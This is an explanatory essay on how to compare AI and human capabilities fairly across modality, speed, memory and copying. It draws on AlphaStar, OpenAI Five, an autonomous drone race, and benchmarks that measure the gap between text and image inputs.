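# Comparing the capabilities of AI systems that differ in modality, memory and copying

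## What differs between the systems, and what a capability is

Researchers, companies and governments compare AI systems with people and with other AI systems to learn what the systems can do. They give them the same exam, match them in a game, or time them on the same task. Two people taking an exam read the same paper at roughly the same pace, each writes with one hand, and neither can look into the other's memory. An AI system may receive as text a diagram that a person sees in print, finish in a fraction of the time, and take the exam as a thousand identical copies. These differences make it unclear whether the person's score and the system's score measure the same thing.

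Most of the systems in such comparisons are large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Separate software splits the text into *tokens*, which may be common words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model takes in these numbers and outputs new ones, which the software turns back into text.

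A model's *weights* store what it has learned. They are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The *context window*, measured in tokens, is the most text or other input that the model can take into account at one time. It holds the user's request, any accompanying documents, and the model's own output so far.

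An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own inputs and memory. A company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once, and no information passes between them unless software transfers it. The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools, notes and instructions. One harness may give the model web search and a file for notes while another gives it neither, so a test score measures the model and its harness together.

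### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In 2024, most language models answered two when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which has three. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) attributes the error to the interface, the channel through which a system receives a task and returns its answer, because the model receives numbers that stand for tokens instead of the letters themselves. The model could count the letters once they were listed separately. When a user asked ChatGPT to list the letters of the word in order and then count the r's in the list, it answered correctly. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) concludes more generally that a model with a perfect ability to count would still fail if it had not learned how many r's the token "str" contains.

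Tokens do not make counting letters impossible, however. If the software cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the number of r's is the sum over the parts, 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Since the list of tokens is finite, a model could in principle store a letter count for each token and add the counts, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on letters within words, found that success at counting depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and only weakly on how the software had cut the word. For locating a letter, the length of the token that contained it mattered most. The channel therefore accounts for some of the failure, and for more of it in locating letters than in counting them.

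A model may answer correctly because it was trained on the question, just as it may answer wrongly because of the channel. By late 2025 the leading models answered the original strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows them failing on slight variations, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. The paper also offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

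### The differences, one by one

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest recent list of what sets digital systems apart. It names six advantages over biological intelligence: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory and memorization, independence from any particular computer, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. The researchers chose properties that grow with more computing power because their subject is how AI might surpass the human level. The list covers what digital systems can do in principle, but a comparison also has to account for what people have and these systems lack. The paper does mention two drawbacks of digital systems: they could be less energy-efficient than analog computation of the kind brains use, and they must convert physical signals into digits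 and back.

On **input**, the advantage depends on the modality, the form in which information arrives. Genewein and colleagues point out that a current model can take in several books in seconds. A person reads non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to research figures collected in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). But the same paper repeats a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes by sight, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. Many models also lack whole channels that people use. Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic released in September 2026, accepts text and images, according to the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). A question about a melody would have to reach it as notation or as a description in words.

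**Processing speed** depends partly on price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode for that newer model that is up to 2.5 times quicker, at twice the price per token. An operator can also slow a digital system down, or halt it and resume later, which an examiner cannot do with a human candidate. Producing tokens quickly does not guarantee a quick result, because models may write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The ten highest-scoring models listed on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late 2026 took from 10 to about 42 minutes per task.

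The usual figure for human **working memory** is about seven chunks, while most leading models on the same leaderboard have context windows of a million tokens. By the common rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of an English word, a million tokens would take a person more than fifty hours to read. But the two quantities differ in kind, because a chunk is whatever someone has learned to treat as one unit. Chess masters, for example, recall whole boards using chunks that novices lack. Training can also greatly extend human memory. One record holder in memory sports correctly recalled 1,467 binary digits after five minutes of study, though a model can receive the same digits in a single message.

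**Stored knowledge** persists across conversations, and people and language models acquire it differently. By the age of 20, a person has encountered between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training text. A person keeps learning every day, but a model's weights stop at a cut-off date, which for Claude Fable 5 was January 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded at its release. The model can get later information only through its context window. Stored knowledge matters in every closed-book exam, since the model has already stored much of what the books contain.

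**Copying** is another difference. Identical twins share their genes but lead separate lives, whereas an operator can duplicate both a model's weights and the memory state of a running instance, so that both copies start from the same past. The operator can also keep a backup or move the system to a faster machine. A tester can give the same system the same question a hundred times from exactly the same starting point, while a person would remember the first attempt. How much many copies add by working together is a separate question, and more copies do not automatically produce better answers.

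**Experience** can also pass between AI instances in ways it cannot pass between people. Brains share no memory, so one person can pass experience to another only through speech, writing or movement, which the other must take in through the senses. Operators can store all of an AI system's inputs and outputs and use the record to train others. Instances with identical weights can also pool the numerical adjustments that learning produces. Genewein and colleagues caution that in tasks that involve making decisions, a record of someone else's actions may not contain enough to learn from.

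### Bits per second

The rate of output looks like the easiest of these differences to quantify. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate the rate for a skilled typist. At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, the typist strikes ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. They find rates of the same order of magnitude in tasks as different as memorizing a pack of cards and playing the computer game StarCraft, while the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

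The 10 bits count only what changes the outcome of the task, so they exclude how hard the typist presses a key. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that all such estimates come from people using a natural body and a fixed task interface, so a different channel might give a different figure. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whom Xie and Alanwar cite, object that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they believe accounts for most of a human's information throughput. The figure is better supported for language, though published rates for language still differ by a factor of three.

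In one study, ten native speakers in each of 17 languages read short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied syllables per second by bits per syllable, which they estimated from how well the preceding syllable predicts each one (CNRS, *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*). Every language came out near 39 bits per second. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, measured recorded English conversations and got 13 bits per second. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each word was from up to 128 tokens of preceding talk, and with that much context most words are far less surprising. For example, "protein" is a rare word, but it is not very surprising in a sentence about eating more fish.

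For the same reason, tokens don't convert to bits at a fixed rate. The information in a token, in bits, is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability of that token given everything before it. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits, and a token that is certain carries none. The number of bits also depends on who is predicting. If a model always chooses its most probable token, a second copy with the same input could in principle predict every token exactly, so the whole output would carry zero bits for that copy.

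Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the model's output speed as 62.2 tokens per second, or about 47 words per second by the rule of thumb above. The table converts this speed to bits per second in different ways and lists a human rate beside each. The last row assumes that the model chooses each token from a list of 100,000, a round number of about the right size, and that every token is equally likely.

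| How the bits are counted | Person, bits per second | Claude Fable 5.1, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per character, five characters per word | 10 (typing) | about 230 |
| 4.04 bits per word, the average Bergey and DeDeo found in conversation | 13 (conversation) | about 190 |
| Every token equally likely | about 70 (the same conversation) | about 1,030 |

When the output of both is counted the same way, the model produces language about 14 times as fast as a person talks and 23 times as fast as a skilled typist types. Using a different counting method for each can produce almost any ratio. Comparing the model's 1,030 bits per second with the talker's 13 makes it about 80 times as fast, while comparing its 190 with the 39 for reading aloud makes it about 5 times as fast. The like-for-like comparison is a ratio of words per second, so converting to bits adds nothing to it, and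 it doesn't measure the quality of the words.

Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defined an "embodiment factor" as computing power divided by communication bandwidth. It is about 10 for a computer and about 10<sup>16</sup> for a person, which means people can pass on only a tiny share of what their brains compute. The human figure depends on a rough estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, but the gap would still be wide if that estimate were far off.

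### Capability, performance and competence

A *capability* is what a system can reliably do on a class of tasks under stated conditions. For example, "This model counts the letters in English words correctly 99 times in 100 if it is allowed to write the letters out first" states a capability that someone else can check, whereas "This model can count letters" is too vague to test.

*Performance* is the score obtained on a given occasion, and *competence* is the underlying ability that the score is meant to measure. In the strawberry example, performance fell short of competence, because the model failed the plain question but could count the letters in a list. Performance can also exceed competence. Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, describes a system that successfully classified photographs of skin cancers but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because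 photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Mitchell complains more broadly that test-makers name their tests after general abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and readers then mistake a high score for the ability itself.

That inference is often safe with people, but Hernández-Orallo explains in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter written for the OECD, why it does not carry over to machines. An ability is a hidden quantity, and a test is an instrument built to measure it in a particular population. People who do well on number series usually reason well on other tasks too. Nothing guarantees this in a machine, and Hernández-Orallo reports AI systems that excelled at one type of intelligence-test problem and could do nothing else. Part of this argument is dated, because it was made when each task typically had its own system, whereas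 a current language model can attempt a wide range of tests with the same weights. But a test validated only on people may still not measure the same ability in a machine. Experiments that vary the instructions or the answer format can show how much of a score is due to the test itself.

### Three questions a comparison may ask

People who say that one system is "better" than another may mean that it has more of an ability, that it would win a contest, or that it produces more for a given cost. For example, a human translator may understand legal contracts better than a language model does, yet lose to it in a one-hour contest and cost a hundred times as much per page.

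How much each difference between the systems matters depends on what is being measured. A test of *ability* has to keep speed and channel from deciding the result. In the letter-counting case, that means letting the model write the letters out. For a person, it might mean allowing more time or providing larger print. Stored knowledge is part of what a history exam measures, but it spoils a reading test if the passage was in the training data.

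In a *contest*, speed and memory help a side win. If both sides in a buzzer quiz know every answer, the one that presses first wins. The organizers decide which advantages to allow, and the result holds under those rules.

*Output for a given cost* depends on everything someone has to pay for, and Hernández-Orallo recommends that evaluations count all of it, including data, computation and human labour. Taking cost into account can change a ranking greatly. On Artificial Analysis's late-2026 leaderboard, which combines nine tests into a single index, the top model scored 65 at $26.54 per task while another scored 57 at $1.01. A buyer with many routine tasks might well choose the second. This is also the measure that copying affects most, since a thousand instances can do far more work in a day than one, though each has the same ability it had alone.

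## StarCraft II: matching what players see and how fast they act

Sight, speed and judgement all contribute to the result of a real-time game, so a win alone does not show which of them decided it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, faced this problem publicly with AlphaStar, its program for playing the computer game StarCraft II. DeepMind at first let the program see more of the game than its human opponents could, and later restricted both what it saw and how often it acted.

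A StarCraft II match usually has two players, who act at the same time instead of taking turns. Each chooses one of three "races" (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. The screen shows only part of the map, so players constantly move their view, called the camera. They can see enemy units only when they have units or buildings of their own nearby. Professionals give hundreds of commands a minute to manage their economy while controlling their army.

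### Ten wins with a view of the whole map

In December 2018 AlphaStar played private matches against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all five games against each. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported the results in January 2019. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on a single map. Wünsch was at a disadvantage because he plays Zerg professionally, but Komincz was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world.

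The game's software sent AlphaStar a list of units and their properties instead of a screen image. The list covered everything outside the hidden areas of the map at once, while a human player would have had to move the camera to collect the same information. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, said in an online question session that the team had relaxed the camera requirement mostly for computational reasons, since a game without camera moves took only about 1,000 moves.

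DeepMind argued that the wider view had mattered little. Its analysis found that AlphaStar switched between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, about as often as the professionals did. The company also trained a version that had to move a camera, and rated it almost as strong as the original on an internal scale. But Komincz beat this version in a live exhibition game. Rock Paper Shotgun remarked in *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* that the program had lost as soon as one of its superhuman advantages was gone.

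One game cannot support that conclusion. The camera version was a prototype that had trained for seven days, half as long as its predecessor, which Komincz had already played five times. The internal rating is also weak evidence, because it came from games between programs. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) later isolated the effect of the view by comparing agents that had learned only by imitating human games. Such an agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time when it could see the whole map and 87% of the time when it used a camera. The wider view therefore helped, at least at this level of play, which is far below a professional's.

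### Why average speed is a poor measure

AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute against the two professionals, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. It took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that the program had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that Wünsch's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

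An average over a whole game doesn't show when the actions happen. Suppose the rules allow an average of 280 actions per minute. A program could issue 80 actions during 50 quiet seconds and the other 200 during a ten-second battle that decides the game. It would stay within the limit while acting at a rate of 1,200 per minute during the battle.

Counting actions also treats them all as equally useful. Someone who holds down a key may register dozens of actions that together do one thing, and a hurried click may miss its target. A program can give a different, exactly aimed command each time. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this makes human and program actions hard to compare. A program limited to the average human count still gets more effective actions than a person does.

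### The version with limits

For the version in *Nature*, DeepMind worked out new conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar now had to move a camera. For enemy units outside the camera's view, it received little more than their owner and position, and not their type. It could perform at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. According to Google DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), a camera move counted as one of the 22, and one of AlphaStar's actions could register as up to three on the game's own counter.

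The shortness of the window matters more than the number of actions allowed. In the ten-second battle above, AlphaStar could perform about 44 actions, or at most 132 on the game's counter, whereas the average limit would have allowed 200. It could still use most of its allowance in the first moments of a fight. In the games it then played, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on the race, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. Its highest peaks were also lower than theirs.

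AlphaStar's reaction time included about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act on it. AlphaStar also decided in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds later, so it could react late to unexpected events.

These rules limited precision less. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can. It could target places more accurately than a person outside the camera's view, but less accurately inside it. The researchers report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from human play. Wünsch, who was an author of the paper and so not an independent judge, found its control "excellent and precise" but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve.

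AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official server, against people who had agreed to join the experiment. Its final version played 30 games with each race. It reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three and placed above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Its best rating, 6,275 with Protoss, was slightly below Wünsch's rating of 6,336 on the server. The anonymity kept opponents from preparing for it, and the researchers note that the games do not measure how AlphaStar would fare against people who played it repeatedly to find its weaknesses.

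The limits also changed how the program played. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Wünsch called its earlier style "a little bit degenerate" because it would often favour one type of unit and end the game with a single perfectly executed attack. After the limits came in, he saw more varied strategies. This fits an experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, in which both tightening and loosening the action limit made agents weaker. Loosening it may have weakened them because the faster agents spent their training refining unit control and explored fewer strategies.

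### OpenAI Five

In April 2019, between AlphaStar's two appearances, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 at Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program received about 16,000 values from the game at each step instead of an image. A human player could obtain nearly all of the same information, but only by clicking on units and looking around the map. The researchers did not believe that this significantly biased the comparison. Testing that belief would have required training a version on screen images, which they considered infeasible because of the cost.

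In 2018 OpenAI raised the reaction time of its Dota program from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no evidence that the program's play changed. In the final version the delay varied between 167 and 267 milliseconds. People take about 250 milliseconds to react in controlled experiments, and probably longer during a game of Dota, where they have to recognize what has happened and choose a response.

OpenAI Five's teamwork differed from that of human players even though its reaction times were similar to theirs. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites the AI researcher Mike Cook, who noticed the program interrupting spells and coordinating powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people. OpenAI Five consisted of five copies of one network, each controlling one character and receiving almost the same data, so all five could respond to an event at once,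 while human teammates have to tell one another what they have seen.

The match also left out most of the game's characters, because OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117. Over four days of public play, OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. One team found a way to beat it ten times in a row, revealing a weakness that the two games against the champions had not exposed.

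### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan and colleagues call a contest unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. They sort complaints about matches between people and machines into seven dimensions: input, output, experience, knowledge, compute, psychological and common-sense fairness. Each is a matter of degree, and some are more important in one game than in another.

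*Input* fairness concerns whether both sides receive the same information in the same form. The camera brought AlphaStar closer to this, but AlphaStar still received lists instead of images. The lists included facts that a person must infer or remember, such as how long an enemy unit needs before it can attack again. *Output* fairness concerns the available actions and their speed, strength and precision. The action limit partly addressed this, though AlphaStar never had to handle a mouse.

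*Experience* fairness means that both sides have played for the same amount of time. Each agent in the 2018 version played up to 200 years of StarCraft II in training. The game had been on sale for eight years, so no human could have played nearly as much. *Knowledge* fairness concerns the information each side has received from others. The *Nature* version of AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded human games before it played any of its own. At about ten minutes per game, watching them all without a break would take a person more than 18 years. AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net did not know that they were facing a program.

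*Compute* fairness would require both sides to have the same computing power, but nobody has a good unit for measuring it. AlphaStar's training took 44 days on 32 specialized chips per agent, but a finished agent ran on one consumer graphics card. Canaan and colleagues consider measuring a person's energy use, but they cannot separate the energy spent on the game from the energy the body needs anyway. Counting neurons or the positions each side examines does not provide a good unit either.

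*Psychological* fairness covers fear, fatigue and other states that affect performance. Komincz said after his defeat that he had realized how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. Against AlphaStar he lost part of his usual method, and his opponent did not tire. *Common-sense* fairness concerns background knowledge, which usually gives people an advantage because they know without any practice that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting. This advantage would matter far more in an unfamiliar game, but it probably mattered little here because AlphaStar had trained so long on StarCraft II.

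Competitions between people rarely try to equalize all of this. Canaan and colleagues observe that sports regulate input and output through weight classes, disability divisions and bans on certain drugs, but treat most other differences as skill. Spectators admire a chess player who has studied more openings or stays calm under pressure, yet they may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

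### Whether a comparison needs complete fairness

Canaan and colleagues argue that a contest between an AI and a human can be completely fair only if the AI is essentially equivalent to a human being. A program that plays from images still lacks the blind spot and blurred edges of human vision, and someone could insist that it move a physical mouse with a robot arm. To match human experience and psychology, it would also need a human life history and emotions. They conclude that winning a game cannot show that a system has human-level intelligence, but they do not consider such wins meaningless. They also think that demands like the robot arm would distract researchers from other worthwhile problems.

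The argument is convincing against inferring general intelligence from one game, but it does not rule out comparing a single ability. Much of a player's skill comes from experience and knowledge, so two players who were equal in all seven dimensions would differ little in skill. No two human players are equal in all seven either, yet their ratings predict quite well who will win.

A comparison of one ability must control for the differences that could change its result. Testers can sometimes remove such a difference, as DeepMind did when it introduced the camera. They can also vary it and measure the effect, as in the test that produced the 96% and 87%. Where neither is possible, knowing which side has the advantage may be enough. In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the biggest Dota 2 tournament of the year, although it had the advantage of reading the game's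 data directly. That advantage cannot explain the defeats, so they are good evidence that the program was then the weaker player of that restricted version of the game.

Abilities cannot always be separated. Strategy in StarCraft II depends on how well a player can carry it out, and the experiments with the action limit suggest that a program with faster control also learns different strategies. AlphaStar's ranking therefore supports the claim that it played StarCraft II better than 99.8% of ranked players with that camera and those limits, but not that it was the better strategist, because no one has measured strategy separately from control. Fitting the interface to each player's strengths, instead of giving both the same one, would not separate strategy from control either.

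### The case for counting the advantages

Some researchers think removing a machine's advantages is misguided. The main criticism of the first AlphaStar was that it controlled many units at once too efficiently. Haomiao Huang, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, replied that this was a good thing, because the research was meant to solve complex real-world problems and the program had found a strategy that made the most of its strengths. Canaan and colleagues agree that fast action and access to more information than a person could process may be extremely desirable outside games.

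This is right when the question is how well a system will perform in use, provided that it will have the same advantages there. Speed usually carries over, but access to information often doesn't. AlphaStar could read every visible unit's properties because the game's software supplied them, while a robot on a street receives no such list of the objects around it. A win that depends on a complete data feed is evidence about settings that have one, such as a stock exchange or a computer network. The notes and tools that developers give a language model for playing a game should also be judged by whether the model will have them in use.

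There is also a practical argument for limits, which Wünsch's account of the program's early style supports. If a program can win through superhuman control alone, training does little to develop its other skills. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that the limitations had made AlphaStar's skills possible. So even developers who care only about results might want to impose limits.

### A drone race in Abu Dhabi

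Recent contests have set different limits on what the AI sees and how fast it acts. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, his company's AI model, and the best human League of Legends team. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and its reactions and clicks would be limited to human speed. In most of the opinions Sheep Esports collected, the human team was the heavy favourite.

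A drone race held in Abu Dhabi that April came close to matching what AI and human pilots could sense, but did not match how fast they could control their drones. Human racers fly by a live picture from a camera on the drone. The organizers likewise limited each autonomous drone to a single forward-looking camera and prohibited any outside positioning system. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) built the winning system at Delft University of Technology and describe it in *MonoRace*. It beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament over two laps of an indoor track with 11 gates.

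Earlier races of this kind suggest how much sensing matters. Swift, which in 2022 became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots, relied on a motion-tracking system in the hall during its development. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that outperformed professional pilots in a hall with such instruments but was only competitive with a champion in a hall without them. The change of opponent may explain some of that difference.

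MonoRace still had information that a pilot lacks. Its motion sensors measured acceleration 1,000 times a second and rotation 2,000 times a second, while a pilot on the ground feels none of the drone's movement. It also used a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that it had no preloaded map. The map was approximate because the organizers did not allow teams to measure the track precisely.

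The larger difference was in control. A small neural network on the drone sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. A person takes 250 milliseconds to react in an experiment. In that time the network could issue 125 commands, and at the top speed of 28 metres per second the drone would travel about seven metres. Pilots make up for some of this delay by anticipating the turns, but they cannot correct a sudden wobble as quickly as the network can.

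The results are less one-sided than the headline. MonoRace finished in 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final, and its opponent recorded no time in either race. Neither side recorded a time in the final. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster over a clean run. Reliability is harder to judge from three races. The system that flew the quarter-final completed five of its seven flights at the event, and two other autonomous teams recorded no time and lost to human pilots.

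The race showed that a machine with roughly a pilot's view and much faster control could fly this track faster than champions. It did not test some things that pilots do easily. MonoRace depends on rectangular gates, while people adapt to new shapes without training. It also cannot detect other drones, and it flew into one in a separate race among four autonomous drones.

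## The same questions in text, pictures and speech

Contests rarely show how much the input channel alone matters, because limiting a drone to one camera, for example, changes the whole race. Exam questions allow a cleaner experiment, since a tester can put the same questions to the same model twice, once in writing and once with pictures or speech. The difference between the two scores is the *modality gap*. A model that scores 90% on the written version and 75% on the version with pictures has a gap of 15 percentage points.

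Converting a question between text, pictures and speech may change what an AI model needs to know to answer it, or how much work the answer takes. Examiners make a similar change for people when they give a blind candidate the paper in Braille, but they assume that the Braille version requires the same knowledge and about the same work.

### Replacing words with pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts pictures in place of some words in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out words and phrases that a picture could show, such as "cards", "aces" or "gas tank", and an image generator drew a picture to replace each one. A model still reads most of each question as text, but it has to recognise the pictures to understand the question.

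The researchers then filtered the results, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. A validity filter kept a picture only if it could stand in for the word without changing the sentence's meaning. An importance filter kept a question only if the judge answered it correctly as text and wrongly once the pictured words were missing. In a last check, the judge described each picture in words and had to answer correctly from those descriptions. The finished benchmark has 1,516 questions and 6,946 pictures, or between four and five pictures per question. A model's gap is

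gap = accuracy on text − accuracy on text with pictures.

All 42 models did worse with pictures. The loss averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B, a small open model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger, but the advantage holds between versions of the same model. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points, while its reasoning version lost 10.9. Instructing ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably shrink the gap.

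Pictures make the input longer, which might lower accuracy by itself. To test this, Hua and colleagues restored the missing words and added blank white images of the same size. All nine models scored within one point of their text accuracy. The researchers also replaced each word with an image of the printed word. This lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7.0 points for seven of the models, a small part of the full gap, so most of their loss came from recognising the objects. For the other two, nearly all of the loss already appeared with printed words. LLaVA-OV-7B fell from 71.0% with text to 31.5% with printed words and 30.1% with pictures of objects. A large gap can therefore mean that a model has trouble recognising objects or that it has trouble with images of any kind.

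Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 213 of the pictures by choosing what each showed from four options. They were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. The wrong options were easy to rule out, which inflates these scores, though the paper cites it as a reason to call them conservative. Each question has several pictures, so if one picture in ten were unrecognisable and these were spread at random, nearly 40% of the questions would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, since the errors clustered in specialist subjects such as virology and the surrounding sentence often helps. Neither person took the exam in either version, so the study does not show how large the gap would be for people.

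### What the filters do to the size of the gap

The benchmark includes only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly as text, whether or not it could answer the versions with pictures. This rule favours text. Suppose a model is equally good in both formats and faces 100 questions with four options each. It knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of them right by luck. If a tester keeps only the 70 questions the model got right as text, its text score on them is 100%. With pictures, it gets the 60 it knows and about a quarter of the 10 it had guessed, or about 89%. The selection alone creates a gap of about 11 points.

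Hua and colleagues avoided the worst of this by leaving Gemini 2.0 Flash out of the comparison. Other models mostly make their lucky guesses on different questions, so the effect on their scores should be smaller, although it may persist in models that resemble the judge. The importance filter enlarges the gap in a second way, by keeping only questions whose answer depends on the pictured words. The gap over all of MMLU would presumably be smaller. The description check narrows the gap, because it removes pictures that the judge could not turn back into usable words.

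The researchers also rebuilt the benchmark with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge for the importance filter and the description check. The nine models they tested on the new set of 1,390 questions ranked in the same order, but eight of the nine gaps grew, and the average gap rose from 16.9 to 19.0 points. Gemini 3 Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, which cut its lead over third-placed GPT-5.1 from 3.5 points to 0.8, or about 11 questions.

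The rebuild resolves the worry that the ranking depended on one judge's peculiarities. It does not show how much the selection rule inflates the gap, because both judges applied the same rule. Selecting questions that a judge had answered correctly *with pictures* would favour pictures instead, and comparing the two results would show how much the rule matters.

The size of the gap also depends on which pictures are used. On 376 questions available with both kinds, models scored 4.6 points lower with pictures retrieved from an existing collection than with generated ones, probably because the retrieved pictures contained more distracting detail. One model's gap was 26.8 points after further training on text alone, but 16.7 points after training on the same data with pictures swapped in, with no loss of accuracy on text. At least part of the gap therefore comes from a lack of practice with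 this kind of input, not a fixed limit of the model.

### Pictures of text

A simpler way to keep the content the same is to show the question as an image of its text. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models each question as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They first asked each model to copy out the text in the image, and their main results include only questions whose letters and digits the model copied perfectly. Even so, GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in all three formats only 90.7% of the time, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did so 14.9% of the time. Evidently, showing a question as an image can change a model's answer even when the model can read all the text.

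The results on pictures depended on visual details that would hardly matter to a person. At a low resolution that people could still read, Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the text perfectly from 57% of the images, compared with 94% at a high resolution. The font made little difference, but most models answered more accurately when the text was red or yellow instead of black.

Models may also do better with text because their training data included published exam questions. To rule this out, van Sprang and colleagues wrote 150 new algebra puzzles with clues such as 2A + B = 15. They conclude that models still do better with text. Nine of the 15 models did, but the other six scored higher with images. Phi-4 scored 22 points higher with text than with images on a set of school mathematics problems based on published ones, but 4 points lower with text on the new puzzles. The two sets also differ in other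 ways, so this is only a hint that memorization accounts for part of text's advantage. The same concern applies to TokenSwap, since MMLU has been public since 2020.

### What a chessboard leaves out

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) object in *SEAM* that images of text mostly test reading. They used chess, chemistry, music and graphs (networks of points joined by lines), which each already have one notation for text and another for pictures. Software converted each item from one notation to the other. The researchers tested 21 models on the benchmark's 3,200 four-option questions.

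A chess position can be shown as a picture of the board or written in full as a single line of text called FEN, but the FEN includes facts that the picture lacks. One is whether castling is still allowed. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and is legal only if neither has moved before. If both are on their starting squares, the picture looks the same whether or not they have moved away and returned. FEN also records whether a pawn can be captured *en passant*, which is legal only on the turn immediately after that pawn has advanced two squares.

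One chess task is to pick the legal move from four options. If one option is castling, the text may give enough information to answer when the picture does not. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and report that it affects very few items, so it can hardly explain their averages. But it shows that two formats can differ in content even in a field the researchers chose for its exact notation.

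Two formats can also contain the same facts and still demand different work. On a board, a bishop's diagonal is a visible line, while a reader of FEN has to work out which squares lie on it. For a graph the advantage is reversed, because a table lists every connection explicitly and a drawing may have many crossing lines. The results for GPT-5 varied greatly from field to field:

| Field | Text, % correct | Picture, % correct |
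|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Chemistry | 91.0 | 75.8 |
| Graphs | 79.1 | 68.4 |
| Music | 80.6 | 34.3 |

Although the gap averages 17 points, models scored slightly higher with pictures than with text in chess, and 46 points lower in music. Poor legibility may explain some of the loss in music. The researchers fitted pieces of 24 to 48 bars into images 600 pixels square, and they checked the effect of resolution only on chess diagrams. Text can also be hard for a model to read. One model correctly counted 11 carbon atoms in a picture of a molecule but only 7 in its written formula, after the software had merged letters into tokens much as it does with "strawberry".

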